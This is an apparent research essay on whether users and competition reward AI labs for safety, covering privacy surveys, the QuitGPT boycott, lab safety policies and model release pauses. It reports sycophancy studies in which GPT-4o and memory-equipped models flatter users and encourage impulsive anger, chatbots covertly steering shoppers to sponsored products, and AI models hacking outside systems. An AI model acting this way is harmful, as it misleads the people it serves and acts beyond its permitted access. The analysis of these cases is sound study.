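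## Do users reward the safer or more trustworthy assistant?

Users reward an assistant for the kinds of safety they can see and benefit from. Many say they would pay to keep strangers from reading their conversations, and in early 2026 a protest against OpenAI's deal with the Pentagon led millions of people to download Claude. But most users don't know how their assistant uses their data, and some behavior that harms them also makes them like the assistant more.

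### What it takes to punish a lab

In safety competition, labs try to win customers, staff or official approval by being safer or more trustworthy. Customers can drive it only if they notice a difference in safety, care about it and are able to leave. Suppose a lab starts letting contractors read its users' conversations. If 40% of its customers find out, half of those want to leave, and a fifth of those switch, the lab loses 4% of its customers. If switching were easier and three fifths of those who wanted to leave did so, it would lose 12%. But if only 5% of customers found out, it would lose 1.5% even at that higher switching rate.

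New users have no switching costs, so a lab with a bad reputation may fail to attract them even when its existing customers stay. New users have also had less chance to see how the product behaves, so they have to rely on what they have heard.

### Which assistant do people trust?

Zou's June 2026 survey asked people to rank AI providers by how much they trusted them. Of the 592 people who ranked both Claude and ChatGPT, 59% put Claude higher. Claude also ranked above Gemini, 66% to 34%, as did ChatGPT, 60% to 40%. Yet only 7% of respondents mainly used Claude, so trust doesn't decide most people's choice of assistant.

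Part of the reason may be that people who haven't used Claude trust it less. Claude's users trust it about as much as ChatGPT's users trust ChatGPT, with 76% and about 78% placing their own product among their three most trusted providers. Among people who had heard of Claude but didn't use it, 41% ranked it that highly, compared with 54% for ChatGPT among its non-users. Zou suggests that people come to trust Claude by using it, but acknowledges that people who already trusted it may have been more likely to start using it. The survey took place three months after the Pentagon protest, so some people may have been ranking the companies' politics rather than their care with data.

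A trusted assistant isn't necessarily more cautious in situations that few users see. *What do AI chatbots do after users decline therapeutic redirection* (2026) tested 17 chatbots in 150 conversations each, all beginning with a user disclosing suicidal thoughts. Whenever a chatbot recommended outside help, the user refused, and the researchers counted the refusals before the chatbot stopped recommending it. All four Claude models were among the least persistent. Repeating advice that someone has rejected may not always be the best care, so the results don't simply rank the chatbots by safety. But a parent choosing an assistant for a teenager might want to know about this difference and would have no easy way to discover it.

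### How much is privacy worth?

More than 80% of the people Zou surveyed were concerned about how companies use their conversations, but roughly 60% didn't know whether their own assistant's provider trained on those conversations. Only 18% had ever paid for a plan with better privacy. Knowing the training policy was associated with using 0.34 more of five protective tools, such as temporary chats and deleting history, while each extra point of concern on a five-point scale was associated with using 0.17 more. Zou concludes that the problem is mainly a lack of information. That may be right, though people who want to protect their data are also more likely to look up the policy.

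To estimate what privacy is worth, Zou gave each person six choices between two hypothetical plans, with the option of taking neither. The plans varied at random in price and in whether they allowed human review, training on conversations and sponsored answers. The analysis assumes that a person picks the plan with the higher value, where

value = β₁ × human review + β₂ × training + β₃ × sponsored answers + β₄ × price + chance.

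Each feature is 1 if the plan has it and 0 if it doesn't. The β's measure how strongly each feature affects people's choices, and dividing β₁ by β₄ gives the dollar value of avoiding human review.

For example, a $1 price increase made people about 1 percentage point less likely to choose a plan. If two plans are otherwise equally attractive, this implies a β₄ of about −0.04. People valued avoiding human review at $11.20 a month, so β₁ is about −0.45. If both plans cost $20 and only one allows human review, the model predicts that 61% of people choose the private one. If the other plan stayed at $20, the private plan would have to cost $31.20 for people to split evenly between them.

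| What people would pay to avoid, per month | Average | For tasks that aren't sensitive | For highly sensitive tasks |
|---|---|---|---|
| People reading their conversations | $11.20 | $9.45 | $15.24 |
| Sponsored answers | $6.46 | About the same | About the same |
| Training on their conversations | $2.97 | $2.42 | $4.35 |

These dollar figures are probably too high, though the order of the three features is more credible. Nobody had to pay, and the questions drew attention to privacy while leaving out other things that matter in a real purchase, such as answer quality. The estimates also exclude cases where people chose neither plan. In the study by Brynjolfsson and colleagues, the median person would have accepted $11.40 to give up all AI chatbots for a month. Taken literally, the two results would mean that human review removes nearly all of a chatbot's value to a typical user. One result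 is an average and the other a median, but it is still hard to believe that so many people would quit over human review.

Even a strong preference has no effect if people can't tell when a lab goes against it. *Commercial Persuasion in AI-Mediated Conversations* (2026) reports a large experiment in a realistic online shop, where chatbots could steer people toward sponsored products, mostly without their noticing. The effect was large when the chatbot actively promoted the products, but small when they were merely shown in a chat instead of in search results. Labels like those on existing shopping sites did not protect people enough. A user who would pay $6.46 a month to avoid sponsored answers may therefore stay with an assistant that gives them, because she doesn't notice.

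### The QuitGPT boycott

The "QuitGPT" boycott of early 2026 is a test of revealed preference, or what people's actions show they want. It grew out of Anthropic's dispute with the Pentagon over surveillance and autonomous weapons. OpenAI announced its own agreement with the Pentagon on February 28. Axios' *Claude dethrones ChatGPT as top U.S. app after Pentagon saga* (2026) reports that a Reddit post about the contract that read "Cancel and Delete ChatGPT!!!" received 30,000 upvotes. Some people also cited a $25 million donation by OpenAI's president, Greg Brockman, to a political group supporting President Trump.

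In the immediate reaction, uninstalls of ChatGPT's US app rose 295% in one day, according to Sensor Tower's analysis *ChatGPT Uninstalls Surge Amidst Deal With US Department of War* (Lee, 2026). Claude's US downloads rose 37% on Friday and another 51% on Saturday, and on Monday they exceeded ChatGPT's for the first time. Claude's revenue from in-app subscriptions grew by about 60% over Friday and Saturday, so some of the new users were willing to pay.

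Sensor Tower gave percentages for uninstalls but no totals, and other figures suggest most users stayed. ChatGPT's US daily users fell 13% on Saturday and 5% on Sunday, but they were down only 2% from the previous week, so much of the fall was probably the usual weekend drop. Worldwide, ChatGPT's daily users rose 3% on Monday. The Algorithmic Bridge's *How Many People Does It Take to Kill a ChatGPT?* notes that even 10 million weekly users would be about 1% of ChatGPT's total.

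ChatGPT was already losing share before the boycott. Its share of US daily users fell from 57% in August 2025 to 42% in February 2026, or about 2.5 points a month, according to the same article. Apptopia's *Gen AI Chatbots* (2026), a monthly brief on app use, puts its March share at 38.7%. That drop of 3.3 points is less than one point larger than the earlier monthly average.

Claude's gains were much larger and lasted for months. Its share of US daily users rose from about 4% in February to 10% in March and 16.6% in July, then slipped to 14.4% in August. In Apptopia's September figures, Claude's downloads were 57% below their March high and its daily users were 12.4% below their June peak. Daily users across all assistants except Copilot had also fallen, by 13.9% from their May peak, so Claude's decline doesn't necessarily mean the protesters went back to ChatGPT.

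However, ChatGPT did not lose most of the users Claude gained. Apptopia reported in June that Claude was not taking mobile users from ChatGPT, even though the share of ChatGPT's users who also used Claude had risen from 1.4% in January to 3.7% in May. A month later, it found that ChatGPT users who downloaded Claude spent 13.5% less time in ChatGPT over the next 30 days, a much smaller loss for OpenAI than if they had left.

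Payment data weaken the case that the boycott caused Claude's growth. eMarketer's *Claude's paid subscriber surge reveals competitive shift in consumer AI* describes card records from Indagari covering about 28 million Americans. Claude's paid subscriptions more than doubled in early 2026, but the steepest rise in new subscribers ran from late January through February. Nearly all of that period came before OpenAI's announcement, though it includes coverage of Anthropic's dispute with the Pentagon. Claude also had new products and a viral marketing campaign. The New Consumer (2026) uses different card data and dates the turning point in spending on Claude to around the end of 2025.

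The Next Web's *Claude is winning over paying consumers in a market ChatGPT has owned* (2026) reported that Indagari's data showed about 75% more paying Claude users by June than in January. This is less than the doubling reported earlier. Either some of the new subscribers had left by June, or the two reports started counting from different dates.

Established ChatGPT subscribers hardly reacted to the boycott. YipitData's retention figures cover six months that include it, and about as many people kept paying for ChatGPT as the older card data would predict. Even if the panel missed some cancellations, a mass departure should have shown up.

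Gemini and Copilot gained the most in popularity over the following months, though neither was at the center of the protest. eMarketer's *Consumers’ preference for AI tools diversifies, shrinking ChatGPT’s lead* reports YouGov surveys in which the share of American AI users who preferred ChatGPT fell by 5.9 points between February and July. Gemini gained 6.8 points and Copilot 3.

The boycott was an ethical protest against the possible harm to others from surveillance and weapons, and against the company's politics. It was not a judgment that ChatGPT had become less safe to use, since the product was the same on February 28 as the day before. This shows that some customers will act on behalf of strangers. But these customers had a well-known company to blame, a rival that had publicly refused, and front-page coverage. They would have none of these if a lab quietly shortened its tests of whether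 its model can help with biological weapons.

Such support can still bring in significant revenue. About 830,000 people paying $20 a month would bring in as much in a year as Anthropic's $200 million contract with the Pentagon was worth. But the Pentagon is also a customer, and it punished Anthropic for keeping limits that protected other people.

### GPT-4o and the demand for flattery

Users sometimes reward behavior that is bad for them, and sycophancy is the clearest example. A sycophantic assistant flatters or agrees with its user even when this is inaccurate or against the user's interests. In April 2025 OpenAI released an update to GPT-4o, then ChatGPT's main model, that praised users excessively, encouraged their anger and urged them to act on impulse.

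OpenAI's *Expanding on what we missed with sycophancy* (2025) explains how this happened. Labs train models partly by scoring their answers and making high-scoring kinds of answers more likely. For this update, OpenAI added a score based on users' thumbs-up and thumbs-down ratings, which can favor agreeable answers. Together with other changes, this weakened the influence of the main score, which had been keeping sycophancy in check. Before launch, some expert testers thought the model felt "slightly off", but OpenAI had no specific test for sycophancy, and the small group of users who tried the model liked it. OpenAI released it despite the testers' doubts and later called this the wrong decision.

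But many users then complained publicly that the flattery made the model unusable, as *LLM Spirals of Delusion* (2026) recounts, and OpenAI began withdrawing the update within four days. So users did punish sycophancy once it was extreme enough for them to recognize. The trials suggest that a milder version might have stayed in place and raised satisfaction scores.

Users protested in the opposite direction when OpenAI launched GPT-5 in August 2025 and removed GPT-4o. Techzine's *OpenAI to kill off GPT-4o, along with other legacy models* reports that OpenAI restored the old model within 24 hours after many requests from paying customers. OpenAI (2026) says that some of them needed more time to move their creative work and preferred GPT-4o's warmth, and that their feedback shaped the personalities of GPT-5.1 and GPT-5.2. In October 2025, OpenAI's chief executive, Sam Altman, promised a ChatGPT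 that could behave more like what people had liked about GPT-4o.

OpenAI removed GPT-4o from ChatGPT on February 13, 2026, when only 0.1% of users chose it each day. Users protested again, partly over the newer model's colder personality (Quiroz-Gutierrez, 2026), but this time OpenAI went ahead. It could more easily ignore such a small group, though 0.1% of ChatGPT's users may be several hundred thousand people.

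People can like GPT-4o without wanting flattery, since a warm assistant can still tell someone that she is wrong. Experiments separate the two better. In *Sycophantic AI Decreases Prosocial Intentions and Promotes Dependence* (2025), people who talked with a sycophantic model rated its answers about 0.4 points higher than people who talked with a less sycophantic one. They also trusted it more and were about half a point more likely to say they would use it again. But they became a full point more convinced that they were in the right, and half a point less willing to repair the conflict they had discussed. A lab can therefore gain more loyal customers from a model that harms them and the people around them.

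The preference may be less general than this suggests. In *From Preference Data to Personalization*, Bhattacharjee, Sheynin and colleagues (2026) studied three large collections of human judgments about pairs of AI answers. In Chatbot Arena, a site where visitors vote for the better of two answers, the winner was more agreeable in 28% of cases, less agreeable in 20%, and equally agreeable in the rest. Agreement was often appropriate because the user was right.

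The results were worse when users made mistaken claims about morality or their relationships. The more agreeable answer then had a 23-percentage-point advantage in Chatbot Arena, but a 2-point disadvantage in Community Alignment, a dataset designed to study the values of people in five countries. Chatbot Arena's voters choose whichever answer they like, much as customers do, so its result is probably the better guide to what the market rewards.

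### Does memory make an assistant more agreeable?

Lock-in and sycophancy could reinforce each other if an assistant agreed more with people it remembered. *Interaction Context Often Increases Sycophancy in LLMs* (Jain, Park and colleagues, 2025) tested this with the conversations of 38 American students, who used a chatbot for two weeks and asked it 90 questions on average. The researchers gave five models ten stories about personal conflicts, adapted from a Reddit forum whose members had judged the storyteller at fault. They counted an answer as sycophantic if it did not even hint that the user had done anything wrong.

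| Model | Sycophantic answers without context | Change with a memory profile, in percentage points | Change with the full conversations, in percentage points |
|---|---|---|---|
| Gemini 2.5 Pro | 30% | +45 | +12 |
| Claude Sonnet 4 | 36% | +33 | +2 |
| GPT-4.1 Mini | 73% | +16 | +4 |
| Llama 4 Scout | 61% | No significant change | +25 |
| GPT-5.1 | 41% | No significant change | No significant change |

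A short profile of the user had a larger effect than their full conversations in three of the five models. The profile came with an instruction to personalize the answer, and Jain and colleagues suspect this instruction mattered more than the facts in the profile. If so, a lab could reduce the problem by changing the instruction, without removing the memory.

Bhattacharjee and colleagues found a smaller effect across 14 models. A one-paragraph profile that matched the user, placed just before her question, raised the rate of inappropriate agreement by an average of 7 percentage points. The rate rose in every model, by 0.3 points in Claude Opus 4.6 and 21.4 in GPT-4o Mini. A profile of someone else had little effect, so the models were responding to details about the user.

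Length alone doesn't explain the increase. A long conversation about mathematics and science lowered inappropriate agreement by 1.5 points, while long personal conversations raised it by about 2. The pattern isn't universal, since Jain and colleagues found that two models became more sycophantic after long conversations unrelated to the user. Both studies used models that the labs have since replaced. Bhattacharjee and colleagues used invented users, and they work or have worked at Meta, which competes with most of the labs whose models they tested.

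OpenAI is more cautious in its explanation of the April 2025 update, saying that memory made sycophancy worse in some cases but that it had no evidence of a broad increase. Better memory may not solve the problem. *OP-Bench* (2026) found that models used more deferential language with memory on, and that more sophisticated memory systems tended to over-personalize more.

This could mislead a user who wants to compare assistants. Suppose her old assistant has a profile of her and usually takes her side, while a new one has no profile and tells her she owes her sister an apology. She may conclude the new one understands her less well and go back to the old one. Importing the old assistant's memory would make the comparison fairer, but might also make the new assistant more agreeable.

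### What business buyers ask for

Businesses can demand evidence that individual subscribers can't get. Before a large company approves an assistant for confidential work, it typically asks the lab for a SOC 2 report, in which independent accountants examine how the lab protects customers' data, or for certification under ISO 27001, an international standard for information security. It also negotiates terms such as how long the lab stores the company's documents, in which country, and how quickly it must report a breach. Subscriptions for businesses now normally include a promise not to train on the customer's data.

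These checks work well for finding out whether a former employee of the lab could still open the customer's files, but they barely test whether the model gives bad advice or helps criminals. ISO 42001, a newer standard for how organizations manage AI, covers more of this, but it certifies that a company has a process for handling risks, not that a particular model is safe.

An indemnity is a promise to pay if something specified goes wrong, so the buyer doesn't have to judge the risk herself. The big AI suppliers offer business customers indemnities against copyright claims, usually on the condition that the customer hasn't turned off safety filters or tried to copy someone's work. This gives the supplier a direct financial reason to prevent such claims.

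Indemnities rarely cover everything an agent might do, and software contracts usually cap other damages, often at a year's fees. Under such a cap, the insurance company that pays $40,000 a month for Claude could recover at most $480,000. If an agent wrongly paid out $3 million in claims, the insurer would bear more than $2.5 million of the loss. It would therefore have a stronger reason than its supplier to test the agent carefully.

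Most of these requirements also only set a minimum. Once three labs have the right certificates, a lab that does twice as much security work as the others gets no extra credit on the form, and the buyer can choose by quality or price. Holmes reports in *Why Some Companies Are Canceling ChatGPT Subscriptions* that some companies had started looking for the cheapest chatbot for their workers. This might explain why the share of the payments company Ramp's customers paying for AI fell from 42.5% to 42% in a month, though such a small change may mean nothing.

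Independent safety ratings could reward labs for going beyond the minimum. The Future of Life Institute, a nonprofit that campaigns about AI risk, publishes an index in which outside experts grade the labs. In July 2025 the experts gave Anthropic a C+, OpenAI a C and Google DeepMind a C−. People in Zou's survey ranked the three companies' assistants in the same order by trust, but this isn't evidence that they had seen the grades.

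Nobody seems to have measured whether such ratings affect purchases. The grades cover things like plans for controlling future AI systems, which have little bearing on whether an assistant will leak a company's files this year. English patients did respond to published survival and infection rates, but those rates concerned their own risks. A researcher could test a rating of assistants that also covers users' own risks by showing it to a random half of the people comparing subscriptions, then checking which subscriptions each half was paying for three months later.

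### Which harms can customers punish?

Customers are best able to punish mistakes that they notice themselves and can trace to the product. In the survey by Awan and colleagues, hallucinations (false statements that a model presents as fact) were among the most common frustrations. A lab that reduces these errors makes its product visibly better, and businesses can measure the improvement on their own work. The same pressure should apply to agents that delete files or send the wrong email.

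Data practices are a weaker case, because users care about them but often don't know what they are. A scandal can inform many users at once, as the boycott showed, but a lab without one can keep using conversations in ways its users would reject. Easier switching would achieve little here unless users also had better information.

Market pressure can reward flattery and hidden persuasion. A user who feels understood gives the assistant a high rating and comes back, and she may never realize that its advice helped prolong a quarrel. More competition could then make the problem worse, since a lab that made its assistant less flattering would risk losing her to a lab that didn't.

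Safeguards that protect strangers can drive customers away from a lab, much as strict emissions tests drove them away from the New York stations. Content filtering was one of the two most common frustrations in the survey by Awan and colleagues, and Grok attracted people partly because its content policy was looser. Some of the complaints are surely fair, because filters also block harmless questions.

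## How have labs' safety practices changed under competition?

The labs have copied many of one another's safety practices since 2023, such as publishing a risk policy and letting outsiders test new models. They have been less willing to keep promises that could delay them while a rival moved ahead. Anthropic and OpenAI held back strong models in 2026, but by then they also faced hacking incidents, worried lawmakers and new laws, so competition may have had little to do with it.

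### How a race to the top would work

Anthropic's strategy depends on a "race to the top", in which one lab's good practice pushes the others to match it. In *We Must Pace the Frontier, Part 2*, Anthropic's chief executive describes how this happens through recruitment (Amodei, 2026). He writes that many of Anthropic's recruits joined because of a particular practice, and that he asks them to tell the companies they turned down why. Once a few have done so, he says, those companies almost always become much more interested in the practice. He says customers and the media sometimes have a similar effect.

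Pressure from recruits doesn't depend on whether users can leave. A researcher with three job offers can choose among them, so a lab has to care about her opinion even if all its subscribers are locked in. She may also care about harm to strangers, and she can judge a lab's precautions better than most customers.

Recruits can only make a lab adopt fairly cheap safety practices. Suppose publishing detailed risk reports would cost a lab $10 million a year, and ten researchers a year turn down its job offers because it doesn't publish them. If each researcher would have been worth $2 million more to the lab than their pay, publishing the reports would bring in $20 million, well above the cost. If the researchers instead want the lab to delay a model for three months, at a cost of $500 million in sales, losing them is much cheaper than agreeing.

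Amodei gives no figures for how often rivals changed a practice, and he has an obvious interest in the answer. Mowshowitz (2026), in *On Dario’s Second Pacing the Frontier Essay*, likes the recruitment account but notes that people who want a job at Anthropic have a reason to praise its practices, so other labs may misjudge what recruits want. He also objects that Anthropic draws its rivals into two races, one toward better practices and one toward more powerful AI. Amodei partly concedes this, writing that a leading company can do more to improve other companies' practices, but that being ahead also accelerates the field.

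### What the labs copied

Anthropic published its first Responsible Scaling Policy in September 2023. According to GovAI's *Anthropic’s RSP v3.0*, no company had published such a policy before. The policy consisted of conditional promises. For example, if a model became able to help people make biological weapons, Anthropic would have to introduce stricter safeguards against misuse and theft. OpenAI published a similar framework in December 2023, and Google DeepMind did so in May 2024. Anthropic (2026) counts the adoption of these frameworks as one of its policy's successes, and adds that some rivals also built filters similar to its own against biological weapons requests.

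Safety frameworks were common by 2025, and Bengio and colleagues report that 12 companies published or updated one that year. Governments were a large part of the reason. At a summit in Seoul in May 2024, 16 AI companies promised to publish frameworks before another summit in Paris the following February, and Meta, Microsoft and Amazon all published theirs around that deadline. California, New York and the European Union have since begun to require them by law. Anthropic says its policy helped to inform these rules. If so, Anthropic may have influenced its rivals mostly by giving governments a model for their rules.

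Some good safety practices began at labs other than Anthropic. OpenAI published a system card, a report on a model's risks and test results, for GPT-4 in March 2023, six months before Anthropic published its Responsible Scaling Policy. Labs now usually publish such reports with major releases, but not always.

Outside testing has spread more slowly. In 2025 OpenAI and Anthropic tested each other's models, but only ones that were already public. Felstead (2026), in *How Antitrust Can Promote AI Safety Collaborations*, suggests that they may have avoided unreleased models for fear of antitrust regulators. The same fear could discourage labs from agreeing to pause together, because a court might treat the agreement as a conspiracy between rivals to restrict output. In the fall of 2026 Anthropic went further on its own and began working with embedded evaluators, outsiders whose access resembles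 an employee's. Amodei notes that a White House accord has since advocated similar steps across the industry.

### Shorter tests and late reports

As these practices spread, there were signs that labs were spending less time on testing. The Financial Times reported in *OpenAI slashes AI model safety testing time* (2025) that OpenAI was giving staff and outside groups days to test new models, instead of the months they once had. GPT-4's testers had six months, while some testers of o3, which OpenAI released in April 2025, had less than a week. OpenAI said that automation had made its tests more efficient.

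With automation, a week of testing could cover what once took a month, so shorter testing isn't always worse. Automation helps less with dangers nobody has thought to test for. One person who worked on GPT-4 told the newspaper that testers found some of the model's dangerous capabilities only after two months.

Several labs also released models before publishing safety reports on them, or published no report at all. Google released Gemini 2.5 Pro in March 2025 and took about three weeks to publish a short report, which outside experts found thin. OpenAI released GPT-4.1 that April without a system card, saying it wasn't a frontier model. xAI released Grok 4 in July 2025 and published its report in August.

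Anthropic's reports have since become more detailed. Its *Risk Report* (2026), published in August, covers models that the company had not released and includes Claude's own review of the risk assessment. Anthropic also says that its precautions would be only "somewhat likely" to prevent a catastrophe if a model had a serious and widespread flaw in its goals that nobody had noticed. Such candor helps outsiders judge a lab, but it doesn't make the model safer.

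### OpenAI's clause about its rivals

In April 2025 OpenAI revised its Preparedness Framework, the policy it uses to decide which safeguards a dangerous model needs. Fortune (2025) reports that OpenAI had previously ruled out releasing any model above "medium" risk, but the new version allowed it to release a "high" risk model if it had taken steps to reduce the danger. OpenAI also added a clause that lets it change its requirements if another lab releases a high-risk system without similar protections (*OpenAI may 'adjust' its safeguards if rivals release 'high-risk' AI*, 2025).

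OpenAI's *Our updated Preparedness Framework* (2025) sets four conditions on the clause. The company would first confirm that the danger had changed, publicly announce the adjustment, conclude that adjusting would not meaningfully raise the overall risk, and keep its own safeguards stronger than the rival's.

A reasonable argument for this is that safeguards prevent few attacks once criminals can get equally good help elsewhere. But the clause ties OpenAI's standards to those of a less careful competitor. Suppose safeguards could be scored out of 100, and OpenAI scores 80 while a rival releases a similar model that scores 40. OpenAI could drop to 41 and still be more protective. If other labs had the same clause, they could lower their safeguards too.

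OpenAI doesn't appear to have used the clause. It promised to announce any such change, so the lack of an announcement is some evidence that it hasn't made one. In May 2026, it still described the Preparedness Framework as the foundation of its approach to severe risks (OpenAI, 2026). That August, it said it planned to revise the framework again, according to TechSpot.

### Why Anthropic withdrew its promise to stop

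Anthropic's *Responsible Scaling Policy Version 2.2* (2025) describes a public commitment not to train or deploy models that could cause catastrophic harm unless Anthropic's safeguards kept the risk acceptably low. The commitment applied whatever other labs were doing, but Anthropic removed it when it rewrote the policy in February 2026.

Anthropic gave several reasons. Tests had been too ambiguous to show whether a model had crossed a threshold. For example, Anthropic's models could pass most quick tests of biological knowledge, but this did not prove they would help anyone build a weapon. Longer laboratory trials finished only after stronger models had come out. Governments had also done less than Anthropic had hoped, and one company might not be able to implement some of the strictest security measures alone.

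In its *Responsible Scaling Policy Version 3.4* (2026), which took effect on July 8, Anthropic argues that if one lab pauses while the others continue, the labs with the weakest protections will set the pace, and the lab that paused will lose its ability to do safety research at the frontier. Anthropic says this has not yet happened but is likely enough to prepare for.

The rewrite was the largest of many changes to the policy, some of which Anthropic made before competition became its stated reason.

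| Date | What Anthropic changed | Its stated reason |
|---|---|---|
| October 2024 | Reassess improved models after six months of improvements instead of three | Frequent tests left too little time for thorough ones |
| March 2025 | Stop promising to define the tests for the next safety level in advance | Dangerous capabilities do not arrive in neat levels |
| May 2025 | Exclude all sophisticated insiders from the attackers its security had to withstand | Misuse by customers was a bigger danger than theft at this stage |
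| February 2026 | Stop promising to hold back dangerous models regardless of what rivals do | A lone pause could leave the least careful labs in front |
| April 2026 | Let the trust that helps choose its board request outside reviews of risk reports | None given |
| July 2026 | Show unredacted risk reports to at least 200 employees, instead of all with regular clearance | Some information is too sensitive to share so widely |

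Each reason is plausible by itself, but the timing of the May 2025 change invites suspicion. The change relaxed Anthropic's stricter security standard eight days before the company released Claude Opus 4, the first model to which it applied that standard.

Anthropic has replaced its old promise with commitments that depend on its competitors. If it has clear evidence that it is well ahead in developing an AI system that can automate AI research, it will delay until it can make a strong case that the system is safe, or until it no longer has a significant lead. If it has strong evidence that every competitor with such a system can make that case, it will delay until its own precautions are at least as good. If one competitor adopts a better safeguard that Anthropic could match at a similar cost, it will make a significant effort to do so, but won't necessarily delay.

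The last of these is a written commitment to a race to the top, but it covers only measures within Anthropic's means. The other two may rarely apply. A clear lead is unusual because American labs are seldom more than a few months apart, and the condition about competitors fails if even one of them doesn't meet the standard. If each of four rivals independently had an 80% chance of meeting it, the chance that all four did would be only 41%.

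Conditional promises can still help when each lab is willing to wait if the others do, as in the middle case of Choi and colleagues' model, but not when a rival would go ahead anyway. Anthropic also says it would strongly consider pausing in other circumstances, but that leaves the decision to its judgment at the time.

Mowshowitz, in *Anthropic Responsible Scaling Policy v3*, treats the rewrite mainly as a matter of trust, because people had relied on the earlier commitments. GovAI thinks it is better for a company to admit its constraints than to leave in place promises it won't follow, but fears that other labs will use the change as an excuse to weaken their own commitments. It hopes they will also copy the risk reports and public list of safety goals that Anthropic introduced at the same time. Anthropic seems to take the list seriously. It finished one goal, an automated way to find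 holes in its biological weapons filters, almost three months early, according to its *Frontier Safety Roadmap Updates*.

### What holding back Mythos cost

Anthropic's best evidence that it will give up money for safety is its restricted release of Claude Mythos, a model unusually good at breaking into computer systems. 凤凰网's *Anthropic CEO长文硬刚！自曝雪藏Mythos 4个月，为AI安全自断财路* (2026) reports that Anthropic finished training a model of this class in February 2026. In April it gave Claude Mythos Preview to selected organizations, which used it to find weaknesses in their own software. On June 9 it released Claude Fable 5, a model of the same class, to the public, with safeguards that sent some requests to a weaker model.

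*I take responsibility* (Constantin, 2026) reports that Amodei described this as holding the model back for four months. He was answering critics who said the company cared more about winning than safety. He said the delay gave businesses time to strengthen their defenses before models with such hacking skills became widely available.

Anthropic has not published an estimate of the sales it lost, but Epoch AI's *Are Mythos' cyber capabilities overhyped?* (2026) allows a rough estimate of how much of the company's lead the delay used up. It put the model's ability to exploit software flaws about seven months ahead of the trend. If Anthropic's lead over its rivals was also about seven months, a four-month delay used up more than half of it. The lead may have been much shorter, because a rival could already have had a similar model in testing.

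Other evidence suggests that the delay hurt Anthropic less than it might seem. Claude's share of daily assistant users in the United States kept rising from March to July, so the company did not visibly lose customers, though it might have grown faster without the delay. Anthropic could also use the model for its own research before outsiders had access, so holding back a product reduces a lab's sales but does not necessarily slow the race to build the next one.

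Changes in labs' safety practices under competition are one of the critics' main complaints. 凤凰网 summarizes nine charges from Nathan Calvin, who works on AI policy, including that Anthropic had let Claude take over 26% of its research and development. Mowshowitz (2026) writes in *Anthropic Versus Anthropic* that the company sometimes does admirable things at substantial cost and at other times is deeply disappointing. He adds elsewhere that circumstances sometimes force Anthropic's choices in ways that outsiders can't see.

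### Did rivals follow?

OpenAI held back its unreleased model Astra for a similar reason in August 2026, after concluding that it posed a "Critical" cybersecurity risk. Fortune (2026) reports that the Preparedness Framework committed OpenAI to pausing development at that level until it had worked out further safeguards. The pause lasted two weeks and was the first time OpenAI had paused any development over safety.

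Anthropic's example may have made it easier for OpenAI to stop. Anthropic had released Fable 5 with safeguards, so OpenAI could hardly use its clause about rivals without them to avoid stopping. But OpenAI had other reasons too, as one of its AI systems had recently hacked Hugging Face, which hosts AI models. OpenAI said the new precautions were not a direct reaction to the hack but acknowledged that it had made them more urgent. Axios' *OpenAI slows release of Astra model citing cyber capabilities* (2026) points out that Anthropic had withdrawn its own promise to pause only six months earlier. In this case, OpenAI was the company that kept a written commitment to stop, despite its clause about rivals.

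TechSpot cites estimates that OpenAI's new monitoring uses about 20% as much computing power as running the models it monitors. At that rate, a lab that spends $500 million a year running such models would pay another $100 million to monitor them, and a rival without such monitoring would save that money. OpenAI's system alerts staff within 30 minutes of worrying behavior and automatically pauses the activity if nobody resolves the alert in time.

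Fortune (2026) reports that by early September Anthropic had announced a pause and a similar monitoring system. It had also moved about 150 product engineers to security work since April. The two labs had therefore adopted much the same measures within about a month. This is consistent with a race to the top, but two companies would also behave this way if both had just had similar embarrassing accidents.

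Anthropic delayed another model in November, putting off the first stage of training by at least six weeks to improve security and the model's behavior, as Lotz (2026) reports in *Anthropic CEO reveals training delay, calls for AI guardrails in new essay*. It had also paused the general release of new advanced models, according to Eadicicco (2026) in *Anthropic is pausing the release of advanced AI models to improve safety*. In June, Anthropic had argued that one lab's pause would mostly hand the lead to whoever continued. Quartz (2026) quotes it as saying then that "the incentive to defect quietly is enormous". The November delay is much shorter than the pause Anthropic was discussing in June, but it shows that a lab can slow down a little without waiting for an agreement.

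*Anthropic hits pause on the release of its next AI model* (Nolan, 2026) reports that Anthropic's shares, which had been trading for less than two weeks, rose about 7% when the market opened after the pause. This may mean investors see caution as good for business. They may also have been reacting to weekend rumors that Anthropic had found a way to defeat encryption. The company had not confirmed the rumors, and some experts doubted them.

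Anthropic also limited how much it would do alone. Amodei wants the law to require a wait of perhaps 60 to 90 days before a lab can use a much more powerful model to help build the next one, but Anthropic will try a wait of 14 days. The shorter wait gives a rough idea of how long Anthropic thinks it can delay while its competitors are free to carry on.

### Did a lab's market position matter?

OpenAI had far more users than any other lab throughout this period, yet in 2025 it shortened its tests and gave itself more freedom to release risky models. If loyal users gave a lab time to be careful, OpenAI should have tested for longer than its rivals. Its lead among users did not protect it from competition to build the best model, in which Google and Anthropic were close behind.

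Anthropic and xAI both had far fewer users than ChatGPT and needed to win customers from it, but they behaved very differently. Anthropic published the first safety policy and held back Mythos, while xAI released Grok 4 without a safety report. This may be partly because Anthropic sold mainly to businesses, which ask more questions about safety, but its founders had also left OpenAI partly because of their views on AI risk.

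Google and Meta have a ready audience for their assistants, so waiting would probably hurt them less than it would hurt other labs. Even so, Google was late with its report on Gemini 2.5 Pro. In August 2026 Meta disclosed that a model in development had hacked an outside system. Office of Rep. Lieu's *OpenAI tightens controls on its new model over cybersecurity risks* (2026) attributes the hack to a mistake by an independent testing company, which had left the model connected to the internet. The accident is therefore poor evidence that Meta was in a hurry, and it shows that outside testing has its own risks.

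A lead in capability seems to affect a lab's caution more than a lead in users does. Anthropic accepted its longest delay when it had a model well ahead in at least one important skill. This fits the theory that a lab with a comfortable lead is freer to wait, but it is one case, and Anthropic was already the lab most inclined to be careful.

### Why the cause is hard to establish

It is hard to tell what caused the pause because so much changed at once. In the summer of 2026, models became much better at hacking, several labs had accidents, and members of Congress promoted an "AI Kill Switch" bill. A TechSpot article also raised the question of how much a threat from Senator Bernie Sanders influenced OpenAI's slowdown. Any of these could have caused the pause without pressure from customers or competitors.

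Staff also put pressure on the labs. Jan Leike, who led OpenAI's work on controlling future AI, resigned in 2024 and said safety had "taken a back seat to shiny products". Axios' *OpenAI blinks first in AI safety standoff* (2026) names four others in senior safety or ethics roles who had recently left OpenAI. Nolan describes a former Anthropic employee speaking to more than 100 protesters outside the company's offices on the day its shares began trading. Resignations can embarrass a lab into changing, but they also remove the people most likely to object to the next early release.

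Better records would help separate these causes. For each new model, a researcher would need to know how many days outside testers had and how recently a rival had released a comparable model. If a lab's testing is consistently shorter in the weeks after a rival's launch, under the same laws, competition is probably responsible. Labs could easily publish these dates, but they don't do so consistently.

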